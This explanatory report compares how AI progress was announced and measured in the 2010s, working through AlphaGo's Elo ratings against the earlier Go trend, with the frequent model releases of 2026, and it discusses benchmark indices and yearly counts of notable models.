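# The pace of AI progress now and in the 2010s: what frequent model releases show compared with milestones such as AlphaGo

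## How was AI progress announced in the 2010s, and how is it announced now?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in computer programs' ability to do tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as recognising objects in photographs, playing board games, translating text or writing software. Researchers measure it with tests, but most other people judge it by announcements, which have changed a great deal in form and number since the early 2010s. The best-known AI event of that decade was in March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of the board game Go. Few other results of the time reached nearly as large an audience. In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies released new flagship models within days of one another. The shorter wait between announcements can make the field itself seem to be moving faster.

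### Papers, contests and a staged match

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. A player has around 250 possible moves per turn, against about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. Decades of work on Go programs had produced nothing better than a good amateur. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo around two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on examples rather than from hand-written rules. One network proposed moves and the other estimated who would win. A search procedure then looked ahead only along promising sequences of moves. The program learned first from the games of human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, according to *From games to biology and beyond* by DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026).

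AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, but the public didn't hear about it until late January 2016, when *Nature* published DeepMind's paper. Six weeks later, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul and won 4–1. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis puts the audience at over 200 million. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to professional commentators but decided the game.

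The other famous results of the decade came out in much the same ways, though with far smaller audiences.

| Date | Event | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, wins the ImageNet contest in recognising objects in photographs, with 15.3% errors against the runner-up's 26.2% | Contest result, then a paper |
| December 2013 and February 2015 | A DeepMind program learns Atari video games from the screen and the score alone: seven games at first, then 49 | Workshop paper, then a paper in *Nature* |
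| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 | Paper in *Nature*, January 2016 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | Staged match with a live broadcast |
| June 2017 | Google researchers propose the Transformer, a neural network design that they test on translation | Paper |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero learns chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone and beats leading programs | Preprint, then a fuller paper a year later |
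| February 2019 | GPT-2, a language model from the company OpenAI, writes several coherent paragraphs in a row | Blog post and paper; OpenAI holds back the full model until November |

Almost nothing in the table was a product. The public could not play against AlphaGo in 2016 and had to judge its strength from the match score and the paper. Programmers could download AlexNet's code and, in stages over 2019, GPT-2 itself, but using them took technical skill, and neither came with customer service, a price or a promise of updates.

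The list was chosen in hindsight from events people still remember, so it will always look sparse beside a full log of recent launches. It leaves out IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as well as thousands of papers that slightly raised a test score. AI also reached ordinary users in the 2010s without an event. Google switched its Translate service to neural networks in late 2016, and hundreds of millions of people got better translations from a model whose name they never learned.

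### Two launches in three days

The AI models that get the most attention in 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then converse, write code and operate other software. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, offered it to all its customers the same day. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying users of ChatGPT were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By the next week, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* listed the model as available in two of the company's products and through its API, which lets other firms' software use the model. Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models in the same week.

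A columnist for the Indian newspaper Mint saw acquaintances on social media greet Fable 5.1 like a moon landing, then call Astra a watershed 48 hours later with no sign that they remembered Fable 5.1.

November 2026, like September, brought several releases. Anthropic announced two models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Google's blog post *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists three new Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. The technology blog TecAdmin, in *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), dates them to 10, 12 and 18 November, so Google released a model the day after Anthropic and another the day after OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI were both replacing recent models. Anthropic had opened the Fable line to the public only on 9 June (Nolan,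 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* counts three new model families from that company between April and early September. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, although Engadget had speculated, in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, that GPT-6 Astra might be OpenAI's last major model for a while because the company had decided in August to slow its frontier work.

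The content of announcements has changed too. DeepMind's claim in 2016 rested on a match score that anyone could follow. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, relies on named tests such as Agents' Last Exam, ScreenSpot Pro and FrontierMath Tier 4, which mean little to an outsider. Prices and speeds take up much of the rest. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $40 per million of output, and says it writes up to 30% faster than its predecessor. In the same paragraphs, Anthropic mentions that in testing before release the model helped solve two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewrite it so that a computer can check every step). These are the company's own claims. If they are true, either result would probably have had its own paper and press conference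 in 2016, but in 2026 each shares a sentence with improvements in robotics tests. This style of announcement may partly explain why great events seem scarce.

The date of an announcement is also a poor guide to the date of the advance, both in the 2010s and now, because a capability can exist for some time before most people can know of it. DeepMind kept the Fan Hui result to itself for more than three months. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public, and Axios reports that OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety tests. The length of these delays depended on editors, lawyers, safety staff and commercial plans.

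### Milestones, releases and breakthroughs

Ten years later, Hassabis calls AlphaGo's win over Lee both a "milestone" and a "breakthrough". The words are interchangeable in everyday speech, and companies use either for a product launch. A comparison of the two periods needs to distinguish milestones, breakthroughs and product launches, because each can happen without the others.

A milestone is a publicly recognised first. AlphaGo's victory in Seoul is the standard example, because no program had previously beaten a player of Lee's rank in an even match, and everyone agreed afterwards that AlphaGo had. When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to match people across most intellectual work. He left it to users to decide whether Astra fitted the definition.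 AGI has no settled definition and no equivalent of the Seoul match, so whether OpenAI has reached this milestone remains a matter of opinion.

A release is a new model or model version that users can get, whether or not it sets a record. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, lowered the price of a given level of performance without raising the best available score. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, gave it 57 points on its general index, according to *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (Mynavi News, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, by then ten weeks old, had the same score, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Sol cost $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra.

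A breakthrough is a new method or idea that makes possible something earlier methods could not do, such as the Transformer. Its inventors presented it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. There was no public contest like AlphaGo's match, and few people outside the field noticed. It became the basis of the GPT series (the T stands for Transformer) and of nearly every large language model since. AlphaGo's combination of neural networks, search and self-play is arguably a breakthrough too, which is presumably why Hassabis uses both "milestone" and "breakthrough". The milestone was the match, however, and DeepMind had the method working at least five months earlier.

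### How researchers measure capability

Counting events of any kind does not measure how much better the programs have become, so researchers rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare different models, or one company's models from different years, on the same test. The ImageNet contest that AlexNet won was built on one. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences no longer show which model is more capable. By 2017 the winning error rate on ImageNet had fallen to about 2%, and the organisers ended the contest. Image recognition kept improving, but this test could hardly measure any further gains.

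The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round the problem by combining many benchmarks, old and new, easy and hard, into one number per model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, assumes that a model's expected score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and a the steepness of its curve. Epoch estimates all these values together from the scores of many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks. As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has difficulty 140 and steepness 0.2. A model with capability 140 should score 50%, a model at 150 about 88%, one at 160 about 98%, and one at 170 nearly 100%. Each model is ten points more capable than the one before, yet the gains on the test are 38 percentage points, then 10, then less than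 2. A harder benchmark still separates the last two models, so the index gives it more weight.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A single value therefore means nothing on its own, but a ten-point difference should mean the same anywhere on the scale. Epoch acknowledges that the index has weaknesses. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, some of the scores come from the developers' own reports, and a model's value can change later as new results are added. The index also favours general-purpose models. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value, and a highly specialised one may score low even if it excels at its speciality.

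METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses a more tangible unit, the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, that take from a few seconds to many hours. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which generally falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need only ten minutes for such a task, and the figure doesn't show how well it would do on two-hour tasks in fields such as nursing or plumbing. Like any other measure, the time horizon can saturate. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the collection, there are too few failures to show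 where its curve would cross the stated rate.

When Epoch introduced the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon. Whether progress is speeding up can therefore depend on which scale is used.

### Does a shorter wait mean faster progress?

It need not, and the reason is arithmetic. Take any measure on which one model holds the best score. Only a record-setting release, one that beats every earlier model, raises that score, and the amount by which it does so is its step size. The rate of improvement over a year is then

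rate of improvement = average step size × record-setting releases per year

The number of model launches does not show how fast AI is improving, because the size of each gain matters too. A field that gains one point every month improves at the same rate as one that gains twelve points once a year, though it makes twelve times as many announcements. If the monthly gains were two points, it would improve twice as fast. Many launches do not raise the best score at all. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, up from 57 for the September model it replaced, but Fable 5.2 had appeared eight days earlier and scored 65. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, found Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and continued to use mostly an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

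## Was AlphaGo a jump ahead of the trend in computer Go?

AlphaGo's two match wins, after decades of amateur-level programs, are the standard example of AI progress coming in one very large step, and they partly fit that description. AlphaGo was probably four to seven years ahead of the trend in earlier Go programs, less than the decade people often quote. Some of that lead came from hardware and staff that nobody had previously devoted to Go. AlphaGo also kept improving quickly for two more years, mostly out of public view.

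### The Elo scale

Programmers compare Go programs by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of the two players. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) rated one version of AlphaGo at 3,140 and another at 2,890. The exponent is then −250/400, or −0.625, and 10^−0.625 is about 0.24. The stronger version should therefore win 1/1.24, or about 81%, of the games between them, but it won 77%.

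Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one at any level of play, and a lead of 120 gives about two to one. A program whose rating rises in a straight line therefore multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent. Constantin (2017) makes this point about game-playing programs in general in *Performance Trends in AI*. DeepMind fixed the scale by giving Fan Hui his published rating of 2,908. It treated 230 points as roughly one amateur grade on the KGS Go Server, where people and programs play each other online. Amateur grades run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals have separate dan grades.

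### How AlphaGo chose a move

The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, such a program plays many quick, partly random games to the end, counts who wins, and increasingly focuses on the moves that have done well so far. AlphaGo kept this search and guided it with two neural networks, a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that estimates the winner.

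DeepMind trained the policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, on about 30 million positions from KGS games. It learned to predict the human player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then played against older versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

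The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, the network memorised the results, because consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner. DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

The search then repeats the same few steps. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree of possible continuations, and at each point takes the move with the highest value of

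average result so far + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search tries moves with a high P early, but the bonus shrinks with every visit, so a move must produce good results to keep being chosen. When the program reaches a position that is new to the search, it evaluates the position once with the value network and once by playing a quick game to the end, then averages the two results. It uses this evaluation to update the averages for the moves along the path it took. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

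Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with parts missing. The full program on one machine had a rating of 2,890. The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the quick games and 2,077 without the policy network. Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program, had a rating of 1,929. Each incomplete version was slightly or moderately better than any earlier program, but most of the advantage came from using all the parts together.

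### Why it looked like a leap

DeepMind's tournament is the best evidence that AlphaGo was a sudden jump. The two leading commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, were 41 rating points apart, and AlphaGo on a single machine was 961 points above the better of them. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone started with four extra stones. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength".

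AlphaGo also seemed to arrive earlier than forecast. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed in *Wired* that programs would need about ten more years to beat the top players. DeepMind's paper describes a win over a professional as a feat previously thought to be "at least a decade away". In January 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, went further and said the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, an observation he credited to DeepMind's researchers.

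However, the researchers had written about what people believed, and a result that follows the trend can still surprise experts who weren't following it. The evidence about belief is thin too. The paper cites three publications for it, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. If the first two contained predictions of a wait of ten years or more, those predictions were right. The third is the *Wired* article, so the only recent support for "a decade" seems to be one programmer's guess.

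### Forecasts, rivals and hardware

The day before the match in Seoul, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that people should be somewhat less surprised than they were. He knew of no careful survey of expert opinion on Go, and the opinions he had heard varied. Early in 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most.

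In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and found that programs would pass the best humans in 2015. He was off by one year if the test is AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers to date superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, which would make him off by two. On either date, AlphaGo arrived slightly later than the 2011 trend implied. But progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage accepts that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015. AlphaGo was therefore early relative to the trend as it stood in 2015.

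Other Go programs were also improving faster again before the public had heard of AlphaGo. Programmers began to try neural networks for Go late in 2014. Facebook's program darkforest, the work of one or two people, reached 5 dan on KGS, two or three grades higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. DeepMind's tournament included neither darkforest nor this version of Zen, so it somewhat exaggerated AlphaGo's lead over other programs.

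Brundage's main argument is about hardware. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which suit neural networks because they can do many simple calculations at once. The largest version that DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs. In DeepMind's own tests, more hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. The same program rated 2,181 with 48 CPUs and one GPU, and 3,168 on the largest cluster.

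He concludes that any claim about a leap in AI methods should first adjust for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games that DeepMind gathered from KGS. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, more than any earlier Go program he knew of, and some of them were experts in computer Go. In his view, comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone means comparing the best that a large team can do with a great deal of hardware to the best that a small team can do with little.

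Adjusting for hardware reduces AlphaGo's lead less than Brundage's single-GPU comparison suggests. He writes that AlphaGo with one GPU would rank only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and its lead over Crazy Stone is 252 points, or about one amateur grade. However, a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating from 2,181 to 2,738, probably because the two networks no longer had to share a chip. The next six GPUs added only 152 points. With two GPUs, which a hobbyist could afford (though 48 CPUs were less ordinary), AlphaGo was 809 points above Crazy Stone and would have won about 99% of their games. AlphaGo therefore had two-thirds of the advantage of the version that played Fan Hui while running on fairly modest equipment. Darkforest is further evidence that GPUs were not enough. Its largest version had 64 of them, eight times as many as AlphaGo on one machine, and still ranked below Crazy Stone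 on KGS.

The case for adjusting for data became much weaker in October 2017, when DeepMind described a version of AlphaGo that was trained without human games and was stronger than all the others. Its design was new, so it does not prove that the 2015 version could have managed without human games, but it does show that the KGS collection was not the main reason for AlphaGo's strength.

There is no way to convert effort into Elo points, and whether to adjust for effort at all depends on the question. Allowing for the size of the team makes sense when judging whether DeepMind's ideas were exceptional, since twenty experts ought to achieve more than two. It doesn't make sense when judging whether Go programs suddenly became much better, because they did, and the large team is part of the explanation.

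### How many years ahead?

AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, measures a sudden jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump of more than ten years in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The one notable exception to steady progress was a four-year jump in 2008, which Constantin attributes to better hardware.

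For Go, the public records allow only a rougher version of the same calculation. At the end of 1997, the leading program, Handtalk, was given an 11-stone head start against three young Taiwanese players training to become professionals, and won two of the three games. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* rates this as about 6 kyu. By 2015, Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan on KGS, eleven grades higher, a gain of about one grade every 20 months. At 230 points per grade, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone comes to the following.

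| AlphaGo's hardware | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Lead in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 252 | about 2 |
| 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 | 809 | about 6 |
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 961 | about 7 |
| 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs (played Fan Hui) | 3,140 | 1,211 | about 9 |
| 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3,168 | 1,239 | about 9 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the starting point is based on three games and KGS grades differ from national ones. Earlier progress was also uneven. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until programmers adopted a form of tree search that could use the extra power. If the experimental Zen of January 2016 is the right program to compare with AlphaGo, every figure falls by more than a year and a half.

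No version of AlphaGo was a full decade ahead of the trend. The two-GPU and eight-GPU versions, which are the fairest comparison with Crazy Stone, were about four to seven years ahead, depending on whether the newer Zen is counted. This is broadly consistent with Brundage's view. He allows that the victory may have come "a few years ahead of schedule" judging by reported performance, and adds that people should have expected something like it, given the big investment.

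Constantin, writing in January 2017, was more sceptical and concluded that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) had not clearly beaten the trend in Go. However, she relied on the *Nature* paper's ratings and Brundage's analysis and had no separate record of Go programs over time, so her conclusion adds little independent support to his. Her more useful observation is that exponential growth in hardware raised AlphaGo's rating at most linearly. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added 278 points, or a little over 50 for each doubling. At that rate, additional hardware alone could not practically have produced the improvements that came next.

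### Two more years of improvement

Different versions of AlphaGo beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. DeepMind rated four versions in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.).

| Version | How the public learned of it | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Win over Fan Hui, October 2015 (published January 2016) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
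| AlphaGo Master | 60 online wins over top professionals, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Paper, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Lee had larger networks than AlphaGo Fan and more training. Its value network learned from games that the whole program had played against itself, while AlphaGo Fan's had learned from games between policy networks alone. The five months of work between the two versions probably decided the match in Seoul. Brundage estimated Lee Sedol's rating at around 3,500. At that rating, AlphaGo Fan would have won about one game in nine against him, and AlphaGo Lee about four in five. AlphaGo Lee won the match 4–1, but this doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because DeepMind used the result when it calculated the programs' ratings.

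The next step, to AlphaGo Master, was the largest of the three at 1,119 points, nearly as large as the famous gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Fan. Master also used a twelfth as many TPUs as the previous version. It replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network, and it used a residual design, in which connections skip over layers and make very deep networks easier to train. DeepMind tested these two changes separately and found that each was worth about 600 points, together enough to account for the whole step. Few people outside the Go world noticed. Master's 60 victories were online games, though the program later beat Ke Jie in person (DeepMind, 2017). Goodhill, in *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go*, gives Ke Jie's rating at the time as about 3,700, more than 1,100 points below Master's.

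AlphaGo Zero had Master's design but learned only from games against itself, starting from random moves. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after three days. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11, close to the 87 wins expected from the 327-point gap between their ratings.

Silver and colleagues warn that ratings from games between versions of the same program come out too high, and they used the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to correct for this. No human was close enough in strength to Master or Zero to provide the same check, so the superiority of these versions is more certain than their exact ratings.

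With that reservation, AlphaGo gained about 2,000 points in two years. Before it, Go programs had gained one grade, or 230 points, every 20 months, which is about 140 points a year. They began to improve several times faster with the first neural networks in late 2014, and did not return to their old pace after a single jump. AlphaGo's matches made this visible to most people. Someone counting milestones would have found one in March 2016 and perhaps another in May 2017, but would have missed the largest single gain between versions, which came between those dates.

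### The dispute over sudden progress

The AlphaGo case still matters to people who disagree about how more powerful AI will arrive. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated the question in writing in September 2021. Christiano expects mostly gradual progress, with slightly weaker systems appearing before each powerful one. Yudkowsky thinks a large jump with little warning is more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces Christiano's side of the argument to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008.

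Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo was a sudden jump in playing strength built on technology that had developed gradually. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a passage in which he says the program contained very little that was new. Neural networks, tree search and fast chips all existed already, yet AlphaGo "broke trends on Go performance". If the same can happen with general intelligence, watching the underlying technology improve will give little warning.

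In another part of his published debate with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump. He explained the jump by saying that hardly anyone had invested in Go, so the first well-funded team could make a lot of progress quickly. He asked Yudkowsky whether the arrival of neural networks would stand out on a graph of the strength of chess programs. It does not stand out in the measurements that AI Impacts collected, at least up to 2018, and programmers had worked much harder on chess than on Go.

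The evidence from Go partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. A lead of four to seven years is a real break in the trend, as Yudkowsky maintains, even if it is smaller than he claimed in 2016. Brundage's figures on staff and hardware support Christiano's explanation. But money does not explain everything, because AlphaGo running on only two GPUs was still far ahead of Crazy Stone, and the largest later gain came from a better network on fewer chips. A large budget may have paid for the search for better methods, but more hardware could not have replaced those methods.

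The two views might be easier to separate if we knew whether AlphaGo's strength also jumped inside DeepMind or grew through a series of failed and half-successful designs, a question raised on Issawiki. The two papers do not settle this, because they give ratings for finished versions and for versions with parts deliberately removed, but not for the designs that DeepMind tried first. They do show that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly during training, although it took a day and a half to go from random play to surpassing the version that played Lee Sedol. Researchers with access to hourly ratings would have seen this gradual improvement, which the public could not see from the finished program.

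## How much more often do new models appear?

New models appear more often than in AlphaGo's day, but the size of the increase depends on what people count. The longest record that covers both periods has about twice as many notable models for 2025 as for 2016. Releases of all kinds by the leading language model companies roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held the best general score for about a year, but its successors have typically held it for about seven weeks.

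### Which models Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI, the institute behind the Capabilities Index, keeps a database of more than 3,500 models going back to 1950. The rules for entry are loose. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, someone must actually have trained the model, and reliable documentation of it must exist. Comparisons between decades use a smaller group that Epoch marks as notable. A model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

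- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- It cost more than $1 million to train (in 2023 dollars), or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model up to then, whichever is higher.
- It has more than a million users a month.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually as measured on a recognised benchmark.
- It has similar historical importance, or Epoch's staff judge it to be equally notable for another reason.

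DeepMind's Atari program qualifies because it set a new standard for playing games and its paper has more than 5,000 citations. A paper on how results in board games change with the scale of training does not qualify, because it has few citations and its experiments used little computing power and were not meant to set a record.

The citation rule favours models from the 2010s, because a paper needs years to collect 5,000 citations. The conditions on cost and users favour the present, because few research programs of the mid-2010s cost a million dollars to train or had many users. The selection also depends on judgement. In a note reproduced in Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by domain* (2025), Epoch's researchers write that the criteria are harder to assess for models from 2020 onward, so they "fall back to a subjective selection".

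The rules also differ between Epoch's pages. The database's main page gives the citation threshold as 1,000, as does the note at Our World in Data, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't mention a change to 5,000. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top ten for training compute when they came out, whereas an Epoch AI download page with files from November 2026 uses the top five. Anyone who quotes a count from this database therefore needs to say which version of the rules it follows.

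Epoch AI's full database is a poor guide to how much more often models appear. In June 2026 it had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onward, but only 131 and 152 from 2010 to 2018. Epoch gives these numbers as a warning about coverage, which it describes as "fair, but less thorough" for the earlier period. The two periods are about equally long, and the 14-fold difference in language models reflects both real growth and more thorough searching. The totals don't show how much is due to each. The full list also includes models that Epoch's staff found during other research, even if they meet none of the conditions for being notable.

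The notable group is much smaller. *Data Dictionary* (spiceoogway, 2026), the documentation for a personal project, describes a copy that had 1,011 models in May 2026. Epoch recommends the notable group for data analysis.

### Notable models per year

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes yearly totals for the notable group. The table compares the totals in HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the second of which uses a copy of the database made 11 months later.

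| Year | Notable models, as of March 2025 | Notable models, as of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32 | 33 |
| 2015 | 28 | 29 |
| 2016 | 50 | 49 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 |

On the newer figures, a notable model appeared every seven or eight days in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match in Seoul, and about every four days in 2025. That is growth of about 8% a year. The count varies a lot from year to year, so three-year averages may be a better guide. The average rose from 37 models a year in 2014–2016 to 104 in 2023–2025, or 2.8 times as many.

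The revisions to the counts are nearly as large as the trend. In the 2025 edition, the number of notable models fell from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might be responsible. In the 2026 edition, the counts for those years are 119 and 98, so the decline is less than half as large. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of notable models rose by 22% in the older data but doubled in the newer data.

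Stanford HAI reports another fall for 2025, from 98 models to 95. This probably reflects incomplete data, since the researchers took the figures only six weeks after the end of the year and Epoch can take months to add less prominent models. If the 2025 total grows in the same proportion as the 2024 total did, it will reach about 150, three times the number for 2016. The totals for some older years have fallen instead, with 2018 losing 14 models. A stricter citation threshold would have that effect, although Epoch doesn't give this as the reason.

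A twofold to threefold increase since 2016 is therefore a reasonable estimate, though the true figure is probably towards the lower end because coverage of the 2010s is thinner. This estimate counts all notable models, including many that were never released, such as AlphaGo. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers offered 45 through an API. Companies produced 87 of the 95 on their own, and universities only one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. The number of notable models that people can use, from companies they have heard of, has almost certainly grown faster than the total.

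Counting only very large models would not help with the comparison. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) includes models whose training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, but the series starts in 2019, so it has no entry for AlphaGo's year. A fixed threshold also becomes easier to reach as computing gets cheaper, so the number of models above it would rise even if companies released new models no more often than before.

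### Every release, or only the flagships

More detailed counts exist for the years since 2023, but they cover only language models from well-known companies. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which counts every release listed for ten companies on a tracking website, has the highest numbers.

| Year | Releases | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 17.4 days |
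| 2024 | 55 | 6.6 days |
| 2025 | 84 | 4.3 days |
| 2026, to 31 July | 55 | 3.9 days |

The number of releases quadrupled in two years, but growth has slowed. Releases rose by 162% in 2024 and by 53% in 2025, and the pace in the first seven months of 2026 was only about 12% higher than in 2025. Some of the early growth came from companies that were new in 2023, including Mistral and DeepSeek, which together account for 53 of the tracker's entries.

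These figures are less trustworthy than Epoch's. Software wrote the Keenable report in about seven minutes at a user's request, and the company says it does not check such reports. The rough pattern is believable, but the exact totals depend on what the tracker's owner counted as a release.

There is no standard definition of a new model. *Visual Reference for Frontier Large Language Models*, another tracker, separates new models from updates mainly by how developers describe and market them. A company can therefore raise its count by giving a small improvement a new name. Counts also depend on whether they include experimental versions. In November 2024, Google released two experimental versions of its Gemini model a week apart, as the programmer Willison (2024) noted on his blog. A tracker of every release could reasonably list both, but a list of finished products would exclude them.

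SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts only flagship models and major new versions. From the start of 2023 to June 2026, it lists 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, eight from Google, seven from Meta and five from DeepSeek. Keenable's count, by contrast, puts OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic, with 63 releases to 27, because OpenAI has released many more small, specialised and revised models alongside its main ones.

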